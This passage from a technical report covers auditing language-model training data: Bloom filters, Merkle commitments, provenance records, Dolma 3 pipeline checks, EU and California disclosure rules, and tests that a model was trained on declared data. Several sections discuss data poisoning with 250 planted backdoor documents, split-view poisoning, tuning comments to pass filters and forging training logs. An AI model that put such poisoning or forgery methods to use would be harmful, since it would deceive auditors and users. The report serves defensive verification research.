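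Hashing short fragments makes the test less sensitive to small changes. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) cuts each document into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and stores them in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each assign a piece to one position, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a piece, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the piece was never added, and if all are 1, it probably was, although other pieces may have set those bits.

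The stored pieces don't overlap, but the program looks up every 50-character stretch of the query, including overlapping ones. A shared passage of 99 characters or more must contain a complete stored piece, so the program will find it. A shorter passage may straddle two pieces without containing either in full. If it starts at a random point, a passage of *m* characters, with *m* between 50 and 99, contains a complete piece with probability (*m* − 49)/50, which is 2% for 50 characters and 52% for 75. If one character in a 5,000-character post is changed, 99 of its 100 pieces still match.

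The filter never misses a stored piece, but it gives a false match for about one in 1,000 pieces it doesn't contain. A 5,000-character post has 4,951 50-character pieces to look up, so a post entirely absent from the filter would produce about five false matches. Marone and Van Durme therefore look for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart. If errors are independent, a chain of two would appear by chance in about one in 200 such posts, and a chain of three in about one in 200,000. Real matches can also be trivial, because common phrases and licence texts appear on many pages. In a large sample of their corpus, 1.6% of 50-character pieces also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 79% of 10-character pieces.

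Their filter for the Pile, an older open corpus, is 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. A similar filter released with the code model *StarCoder* (2023) is 26 GB. At the same ratio, and assuming about four characters per token, a filter for Olmo 3's pretraining mix would need roughly 700 GB.

A public filter lets people check for their text without asking the developer, but it also lets them test guesses about secret text. Storing only pieces that don't overlap gives some protection. If the filter held every overlapping 50-character piece, someone who knew 50 characters of a document could find the next character by trying each possible one, and repeat this to recover the whole text. With separate pieces, they have to guess 50 new characters at once.

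The guarantee against missed pieces also depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer could leave some documents out of the filter. An auditor with access to the corpus can rebuild the filter and compare its hash with one that the developer published alongside the root. Even a correct filter won't find translations, paraphrases, or text with a change in every piece. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reproduced passages although none of the passages' word sequences were in the training data. A model may therefore be able to produce a text even when the search finds no match.

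### Deleting a document

A developer may have to delete a document because it contains private information, infringes copyright or is illegal to possess. The tree can still be used if the developer keeps the document's leaf hash. In the toy tree, if the developer erased the text of page 5 but kept the number 71, the root would still be 96 and proofs for the other seven pages would work as before.

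But nobody can then examine what the deleted page said. A developer who erased 0.01% of a ten-billion-document corpus would leave a million unreadable leaves, and 250 planted documents could easily be among them. A dishonest developer could cite privacy to justify deleting exactly the documents an auditor would want to see. Logging the position, date and reason for each deletion would help, as would letting an auditor read the document before deletion where the law allows.

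If the remaining hash is a plain hash, anyone with a copy of the deleted document can confirm that it was in the corpus. If the leaf includes a secret random value, the developer can erase that value as well, so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses. But then the person whose private information was in the document can no longer prove that the document was in the corpus.

Transparency logs make deletion harder because, as transparency.dev notes, nobody can remove or change an entry after adding it. Developers should therefore log only roots and keep documents out of the log. The image lists that Carlini and colleagues want to make transparent should also stay out, since a caption can name a private person and an address can lead to an illegal image. A maintainer can instead put the addresses and captions in a Merkle tree and log its root.

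Deleting an entry from a list of image addresses like LAION-5B doesn't delete the image, and the old list would still direct people to it. Suppose a maintainer withdraws such a list because some entries point to illegal images, then reissues it without them. The new list has a new root, but models trained on the old list are still tied to the old root. An auditor can check that the maintainer changed nothing else by putting the removed entries' leaf hashes back in their original positions among the remaining entries and recomputing the old root. To examine the removed entries, however, the auditor would need the entries themselves, which the maintainer can no longer safely share.

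## Recording where documents came from and how they were processed

A commitment fixes the text of each document, but an auditor may also want to know which website the text came from and whether the declared filters really produced it. Provenance records hold this information. Suppose a blogger publishes a recipe for rye bread, a reader posts a comment under it, and a crawler fetches the page. The record for this page should contain:

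- the address, including any redirects
- the time of the fetch
- the server's response, with its headers and IP address
- a hash of the response and a hash of the extracted text
- licence signals, such as a licence on the page, a notice against text mining, and the site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch.

Websites change their licence terms, so the developer should save these signals when it fetches a page. *Lit2Vec* (2026) describes a chemistry corpus that stores a snapshot of licence data from three databases for every paper. A missing signal doesn't mean that the website gave permission. *RefinedGAW* (2026), about a corpus of German academic websites, notes that machine-readable objections to text mining did not exist for most of the period since the corpus's crawls began in 2012.

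### What Common Crawl already stores

Common Crawl saves most of these items in WARC files, a standard format for web archives. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows an example record for a radio station's web page, with the URL, the capture time to the second, the server's IP address and headers, the page itself, and two hashes. Common Crawl has also archived robots.txt files separately since August 2016.

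The hashes in these records are weaker than a developer's own commitment would be. They use SHA-1, an older function for which researchers have found different files with the same hash. The contents list of ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017) marks a record's identifier, length, date and type as mandatory, but not its hashes. A mismatch also doesn't prove tampering. Lindahl's *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?* (2024) discusses Common Crawl records that fail the check and mentions a disagreement about what the hash should cover when a server sends a page in chunks. A developer can avoid these problems by computing SHA-256 over each complete record.

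Some records are also incomplete because of Common Crawl's size limit. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* reports that in one 2023 crawl, the limit truncated about 2% of web pages but 25.6% of PDFs. Hugging Face had to download the truncated PDFs again. The record for each of these files needs the date of the second download, because the file may have changed since the crawl.

An auditor can check a few thousand pages without downloading a whole crawl, because Common Crawl's index gives the position of each record. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) used the index to fetch only the Turkish pages.

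Published corpora keep only part of the original record. A Hugging Face preview of Dolma 3 shows each web page's crawl, address, date, text hash and filter scores, but neither the server's response nor a hash of it. A sample of FineWeb-Edu, also on Hugging Face, adds the record's identifier and the path of its crawl file, which can be used to find the original page. RefinedGAW's developers published addresses and metadata without the text because European law on sharing such corpora is unsettled. Their download tool fetches whatever is at each address now, which makes the split-view attack possible.

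### One page through the Dolma 3 pipeline

The table lists what an auditor needs to repeat each step. Olmo 3's developers applied most of these steps to web pages for pretraining. They used models to rewrite text mainly for the later training stage, which used selected data.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Repeatable on one page? |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Raw page, extractor version, settings | Yes |
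| Rules on address, length, symbols and repetition | Blocklists, spam phrases, thresholds | Yes |
| Language filter | Classifier file, threshold | Yes |
| Removal of duplicates | The other pages, random seeds, division of the data | Partly |
| Topic and quality scores | Classifier files, cut-off scores | Yes |
| Rewriting by a model | Source text, prompt, model version, settings, output | Rarely exactly |
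| Mixing | Share and number of copies for each group, random seed | Yes |
| Tokenisation | Tokenizer file, rules for joining and splitting documents | Yes, given the neighbouring documents |

A program called Resiliparse extracts the text of the rye bread page, usually including the comment, but another version might keep different lines. For some crawls, Ettinger and colleagues reused text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted, so the auditor would need DCLM's version and settings too. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) cites a review of dataset-documentation tools that found no fields for this kind of information, although FinePDFs records the extractor for every document. The language filter then estimates the probability that the page is in English. Graf and colleagues used a threshold of 0.65 when they reran it.

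At the deduplication stage, whether a page stays in the corpus depends on other pages. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which cut the web data from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then used MinHash to find near-copies. MinHash breaks each text into short overlapping fragments, applies many random hash functions to them, and keeps the smallest result from each function. For any one function, two texts have the same smallest result with probability *J*, the number of distinct fragments they share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two together.

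MoganBert-TR's developers arranged these results in 14 groups of eight. Two texts become candidates for removal if all eight results match in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *J*<sup>8</sup>)<sup>14</sup>.

This probability is 77% for *J* = 0.75 and more than 99.9% for *J* = 0.9. Two honest runs with different random functions would disagree about a pair with *J* = 0.75 roughly 35% of the time, so the developer has to record the random seed.

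A developer can justify removing the recipe by showing the near-copy that stayed. Showing that a page had no near-copy is harder. Dolma 3's developers divided the data into 32 parts for this step, so an auditor would have to search the roughly 400 million documents in one part. The dataset's contents also depend on the rule for choosing which copy to keep. Dolma 3 keeps the most recent one, so if someone posted the comment between two crawls, the version with the comment would survive.

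A third pass removes passages of at least 500 bytes that occur more than once, but keeps at least one copy of each. It deleted 14% of the remaining text. The Dolma 3 preview has a field for the deleted ranges, which an auditor could use to reconstruct the edit.

One classifier assigns the page to one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. The pipeline then divides the pages in each topic by score into 20 bands of equal size. An auditor can recompute the score from the page alone, but the band depends on the scores of all other pages in the topic. If the developer records the 19 cut-offs for each topic, 456 numbers in total, the auditor can check the band as well.

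Ettinger and colleagues published both classifiers. When a developer withholds a classifier, an auditor can check only that the recorded scores lead to the recorded decisions. The developer could still commit to a hash of the classifier and let the auditor run the classifier on the developer's machines.

About 58% of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mix of selected text comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. For example, they used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages. An auditor can download Qwen3 and repeat a request with the same random seed, but small arithmetic differences between processors can change one word and then the words after it. GPT-4o mini runs on OpenAI's servers, so an auditor can repeat a request only if OpenAI keeps the same version available.

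When a language model rewrites a document, the practical solution is to commit to the output as a new document and link it to its source and prompt. An auditor can then judge whether the output is a plausible answer to the prompt, but not whether the model wrote it. Rewriting doesn't reliably remove planted text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, about two thirds of planted false or biased claims kept their meaning after rewriting.

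The pretraining data also contains text that is model-written in a sense. Academic PDFs supply 13.6% of its tokens, and a model called olmOCR transcribed most of their pages. The developers used several versions of olmOCR, from 0.1.49 to 0.1.53, so each document's record needs to include the version used.

Ettinger and colleagues chose each source's share of the training data by training many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes and predicting which mix would work best. An auditor can check the result from the chosen shares and the number of copies of each page, without repeating this search. Tokenisation is easy to repeat once the auditor has the tokenizer file and the rules for joining documents.

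### Linking the steps

To connect the steps, the developer can publish a statement for each one. For step *k*, the statement contains

(*R*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, *R*<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *R*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the Merkle root of the input and *R*<sub>*k*</sub> that of the output. The value *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is a hash of the program with all the software libraries it uses, and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is a hash of the settings, including blocklists, classifier files and random seeds. The auditor checks that each step's output root is the next step's input root. If someone replaced a file between the language filter and the removal of duplicates, the two roots would differ.

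Data from other sources also needs an input root. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains only the web pages and PDFs, and links to other repositories for code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The files at those links could later change, so the developer should commit to the copies it used.

The roots don't show what happened to an individual page. To record this, each step also needs a committed list with one line per input document, giving the input's hash, the decision and the output's hash. For the rye bread page, the language filter's line might read "kept, English 0.93", followed by the hash of the unchanged text. Removed pages need a line as well, or the developer could drop documents without explanation.

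Recording only the settings would miss errors in the run itself. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), the settings for a small training corpus gave medical papers from PubMed a 40% share. The retrieval program couldn't read that dataset, so the corpus received no PubMed papers, and another source grew to 71% despite a 35% limit. The program gave no error message, and the developers found the problem only when they checked the shares in the finished corpus.

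### Re-running a random sample

An auditor can test the statements without repeating the whole pipeline:

1. The developer publishes the statements and lists.
2. The auditor chooses documents at random. This has to happen after publication, or the developer could process just those documents honestly.
3. The developer supplies each document's input and output for the step, with inclusion proofs.
4. The auditor runs the committed program on the inputs and compares the hashes of the results with the committed ones.

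The auditor should sample both the inputs and the outputs of a processing step. Sampling inputs can reveal pages that the developer wrongly removed, while sampling outputs can reveal documents that the developer inserted, since an inserted document has no valid input.

If a share *d* of the documents deviates from the declared process, a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them with probability

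1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*d*.

| Deviating documents | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 250 out of 9.7 billion | About 116 million |

The last row uses the size of Dolma 3's web data and the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment. A sample of 3,000 would include one of those documents in about one audit out of 13,000. A sample of 116 million is 1.2% of the data, and its raw pages would take up about 5 TB at the average page size of the August 2026 crawl. A well-funded auditor could run extraction and filtering on that sample, but not deduplication.

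These figures assume that an honest run reproduces every document exactly. If 1% of documents come out differently for innocent reasons, such as a different library version, a sample of 10,000 would contain 100 mismatches, give or take 10. Ten more from tampering would be hard to notice unless the auditor investigated every mismatch.

The calculation doesn't cover comments that outsiders post on real web pages. If the declared pipeline keeps these comments, the pages containing them don't deviate from it, so even a complete re-run would reveal nothing wrong.

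### Formats for provenance records

Several standard formats can hold parts of such a record. They differ in which information an auditor can check with a hash or signature and which is only asserted.

Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a common metadata format for machine-learning datasets. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets use it. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML include it in their dataset pages, and Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. Repositories can generate the metadata automatically from existing documentation, so that count doesn't show how many maintainers have recorded provenance.

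MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets maintainers give a SHA-256 hash for each file, and strongly recommends but doesn't require this for datasets with numbered versions. In its opening example, the "sha256" values have 32 characters, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash. Version 1.1 added fields for the origin of a dataset, a file or a single value. These can contain a label such as "Web Crawl 2023-10" and the name of the organisation responsible, but a reader can't check the label from its contents. A developer could add the root of each processing step to these fields.

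The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, developed a format for describing data that businesses buy and exchange. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members wrote version 1.0.0, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS (2025) then took over the work with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a draft dated 7 May 2026, open for comment until 12 June. OASIS says that Hugging Face's model cards, which describe models, include the Alliance's metadata. The format mainly records a supplier's statements about source, consent and permitted use. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify such statements by querying a model, and that complaints from people who know the facts may expose a false one.

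SPDX is a format for software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Version 3.0, released in 2024, added sections for AI models and datasets. An SPDX file can include hashes of a dataset's files and list the dataset as a model's training data. The hashes commit the developer to those exact files, but the developer only asserts that the model was trained on them.

C2PA, which camera makers and software companies use for images and video, binds a file to its record more strongly. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement that includes a hash of the file, so a reader can detect changes to the file or the statement. The signature identifies who made the statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. C2PA is also of little use for a text corpus, because the extracted text doesn't match the signed hash of the original file.

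A more general international standard, ISO/IEC 5181, had reached its final draft by July 2026, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

### What the first observer can't establish

Every later check depends on trusting whoever first fetched the page. If Common Crawl's copy of the rye bread recipe were false, every hash and re-run based on it would still match. The encrypted connection between the crawler and the website doesn't prove that the copy is genuine, because both sides hold the keys that protect the page in transit, and the crawler could have used them to forge a record of the exchange.

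A second, independent archive can help check a crawled page if it captured the page at about the same time. This check is harder for Olmo 3's PDFs because the developers collected 238 million of them with their own crawler. Even an unaltered crawl contains only what the servers sent, and some sites send crawlers different text than they send human readers.

A document's recorded address may be accurate but misleading, for example if someone has bought a blog's expired domain. Recording when the domain last changed owners would help an auditor notice this. It would not help if the document's last paragraph is a comment that a stranger left on the blog, because the blogger still owns the site, the fetch time is correct and the hashes match.

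Extraction programs could label passages that came from a comment section, since the page's code often marks where the comments are. An auditor could also recover this information from the raw page if the provenance record points to that page. But the label would show only that a passage was a comment, not who wrote it, because commenters can type any name and one person can post under thousands of them.

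## What developers must disclose about training data, and what they publish

The commitments and provenance records described so far are voluntary. The two best-known laws on disclosing training data, the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, require only a written summary. Neither requires a developer to publish a hash of the corpus or to let outside auditors examine it.

### The European Union's summary form

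Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form. The form covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

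| Data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets, including Common Crawl snapshots | Name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest |
| Pages from the developer's own crawler | Crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
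| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the developer used any, and its type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data from users | Whether the developer used any, its type, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Its type and the models that generated it |

Developers must also describe how they respected objections to text mining and how they removed illegal content.

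These answers are too general to identify a corpus. The middle size range spans a factor of 10,000, so a corpus of one billion tokens would fall in the same range as Olmo 3's mix of 5.93 trillion. To protect trade secrets, the Commission doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. A developer could add or delete 250 planted documents without having to change the summary.

The list of domains is the most detailed item. If a developer's crawler reached as many domains as Common Crawl's did in November 2026, the list would contain about 3.4 million names. The developer wouldn't have to list the other 90% of domains, which could include small blogs with planted comments. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular unlisted domain. A developer that used only Common Crawl wouldn't need to list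 any domains, but the name of the crawl would be more useful to an auditor than a list of domains, because the crawl's raw pages are public.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, left the dates for Article 53 unchanged, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

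The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care. These rules require training data to be representative and as free of errors as possible, which is the closest the Act comes to a check on content. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

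The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, obtain access to it and order changes. But according to the Commission's notice, the Office won't assess individual works or check whether a developer used specific content. When it supervises the summaries, it therefore mostly checks whether developers have filled in the form properly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could help when nobody outside the company can test a summary, because an employee may know that it is false.

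### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal information.

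The first version of the bill would have required more. As Shen and colleagues recount, legislators responded to industry objections by changing "a description" of the datasets to a high-level summary and allowing general ranges for the number of data points. They also limited the bill to generative AI. The law prescribes no standard form for disclosures and assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect those penalties.

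Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that forced disclosure destroys trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. In May, xAI asked a federal appeals court to overturn this decision, according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in July supporting transparency. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

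### Official security guidance

Government security advice comes closer to the methods in earlier sections. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organisations use hashes to detect changes in data, sign revisions digitally, and track provenance in a signed, append-only log. They also discuss split-view poisoning and frontrunning, the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. They advise dataset maintainers to counter split-view poisoning by attaching hashes to the raw data so that downloaders can check it.

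The guidance is voluntary and is meant to help organisations protect their own data. A developer could follow all of it without showing a hash to anyone outside the company.

### What developers publish

The Allen Institute for AI, one of the most open developers, publishes Olmo 3's training data and the tools that processed it. Outsiders can commit to this corpus without the developer's help by downloading the files, computing a Merkle root and having it timestamped.

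The leading commercial developers publish far less. Shen and colleagues compared the first documents that three of them posted under AB 2013:

- OpenAI posted a short document that names broad categories: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.
- Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services. It acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.
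- Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic in the law, including how it acquired and processed data.

None was specific enough, in their view, to protect personal data or copyright.

Compliance with the European rule began slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. One possible reason, suggested in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), is that the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone.

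The number of summaries rose as enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in early August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the form, how they comply with copyright rules. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The count of 46 is preliminary because one summary can cover several related models.

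The lab grades each summary using 242 checks. It gives one grade for transparency, based on how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and another for usefulness, based on how easily people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
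| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

A good grade doesn't prove that a summary is true, because the graders can't compare it with a corpus they have never seen.

Many of the omissions matter to an auditor. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't say which crawl, so nobody could look up the pages. Some wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, left it unclear what the developer had done. The summaries were also hard to find. For example, OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation.

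No frontier developer is known to have published a hash or Merkle root of its pretraining corpus. A developer could enter one on the European form, where most sections end with a box for voluntary comments.

### Why a summary may not achieve its purpose

Shen and colleagues argue that current policy suffers from three fallacies. The first, which they call the specification gap, is that the information a law requires often can't serve the law's stated purpose. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data learns little from a statement that the corpus contains some personal data. They need an answer about their own documents, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires developers to give one. Similarly, judging whether a corpus is representative requires a large random sample or the whole corpus.

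The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with US nutrition labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it randomly sampled had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, but it later stopped these checks. Training data is harder to check than food because an inspector can buy and analyse a food product but can't recover a training corpus by querying the model.

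Even accurate disclosures may not change what companies do, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Consumers can't choose a model with better data practices if all the good models are trained on much the same web pages. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After food labels had to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting. A developer could similarly list thousands of sources without indicating which ones matter.

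A commitment would help most with enforcement. If the AI Office or a court had access to the committed corpus, it could recount the tokens, list the domains and search for a source that the developer denied using. The developer couldn't substitute a cleaner copy. The other two gaps would remain, because the public can't learn anything about the data from a hash, and a hash doesn't give anyone a better model to choose. Shen and colleagues mention dataset commitments only as a direction for research, together with proofs that each training step used the committed data.

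Shen and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. Without a root from an earlier commitment to the dataset, the owners have to trust that nobody has altered the copy they inspect.

### The reasons for secrecy

Developers' main public argument against disclosure is that their data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit, xAI said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted material that it obtained from other people. Still, how a developer selects and mixes its data can be valuable. The Allen Institute trained many small models to choose Olmo 3's mix, and a competitor can now copy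 that mix without training them. This is a good reason to keep some details private, but not to withhold a root, which reveals almost nothing about the documents.

Fear of lawsuits is a stronger motive for avoiding even a secret commitment. US law has not yet settled whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, so an honest disclosure could expose a developer to large claims. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for incomplete disclosure to the risk of a copyright or privacy case. A root would add to that risk because it would stop the developer from quietly deleting pirated books before a court-ordered inspection. But stopping such deletions would benefit the people whose rights are at stake, so the developer's wish to avoid a root is a poor argument against requiring one.

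Openness could also help attackers. Graf and colleagues note that open projects such as Olmo disclose their exact sources and publish their filtering tools, so an attacker can test planted text against the filters before posting it. A list of crawled domains would show attackers where to post. It is still unknown how much this information helps, although Graf and colleagues tried tuning comments to Dolma 3's filters and found no significant gain. Secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone can look up which pages Common Crawl has collected. Publishing a root doesn't help an attacker get past the filters. A developer worried about poisoning could therefore publish the root, keep the filter settings private, and show both the corpus and the settings to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

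*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a more radical alternative, in which a national public trust would scrape the web and license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust could publish a root for each release, and developers could not alter the official copy. However, a planted document that got past the trust's filters could reach every developer that used the data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that setting up the trust would take considerable political will, and that synthetic data could make developers less dependent on it. The trust would also have to verify that developers had not trained on anything else.

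## Checking that a model was trained on the committed data and nothing else

A developer could commit to a million harmless recipe pages and then train a model on something else. The commitment would still verify, because a Merkle root depends only on the documents. An auditor needs evidence about the training run to connect the corpus to the model. Statistical tests for traces that recent training data leaves in a model take the least compute. Re-running some of the training steps takes more, and mathematically proving that the developer computed the steps correctly takes the most.

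### Testing for traces of the declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a test for an auditor whom the developer trusts with confidential material. The developer gives the auditor the data in training order, the code, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint could have come from training on the data listed just before it.

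The test works because a language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. Let the loss *L*(*d*, *W*) measure how badly a model with weights *W* predicts document *d*. The memorisation of *d* is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out text) − *L*(*d*, *W*),

where held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. If the developer trained on *d* between two checkpoints, *M* should jump from the first to the second. It then declines as training continues.

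The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to detect fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging two real ones. At that sampling rate, the new tests required about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

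The auditor can also estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Suppose the change in memorisation is below some low value for 10% of held-out documents. Few of the documents that the developer trained on should fall below that value. If 2% of the declared documents do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them. In the experiments, this estimate could distinguish honest training from training that left out 5% of the data.

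The memorisation test misses added data because the auditor can only measure memorisation of documents on the list. Choi and colleagues confirmed this by adding undeclared text to one 1,000-step segment of training. The test showed no difference. But the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it exposed the addition.

That second signal depends on the amount of added text. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tried was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment totaled 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect such small additions, including inserted backdoors.

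### Re-running steps, and the forging objection

An auditor can detect undeclared data without knowing what it is by repeating a training step. To allow this, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that developers log saved weights, the data used to get from one set of weights to the next, signatures of that data, and the training settings. The auditor loads the weights from before a step, applies the declared update rule to the declared batch, and compares the result with the next recorded weights. If the developer secretly added documents to the batch, the recomputed weights should differ from the recorded ones.

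Even honest results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds the result to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the work in training, may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The auditor therefore accepts a step if

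‖*w*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *g*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub>, *B*<sub>*t*</sub>)‖ ≤ *ε*,

where the left side is the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights and *ε* is a small tolerance.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a dishonest developer can exploit this tolerance. A training step depends on the average effect of the examples in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. If the examples were plain numbers, the batches {2, 8} and {4, 6} would both average 5. A developer who had trained on the first batch could claim to have used the second and deny using 8. Their attack draws many random batches from permitted data and picks the one that best reproduces the recorded step. They concluded that a training log can't formally prove that the developer did not use a particular document.

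Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested how well such forgeries would hide among rounding errors in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They repeated honest training steps to measure the normal variation, then compared it with the errors left by existing forging attacks. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance from honest runs would notice them. They also studied exact forgeries. Infinitely many batches may produce the same update if the examples can contain any real numbers, but actual data is more restricted. Image pixels, for instance, are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that finding a valid exact forgery may be infeasible even for simple models.

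A developer who has to commit to the training order in advance has much less room to forge. Choi and colleagues derive the order from a random seed computed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ‖ *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>) ‖ *r*),

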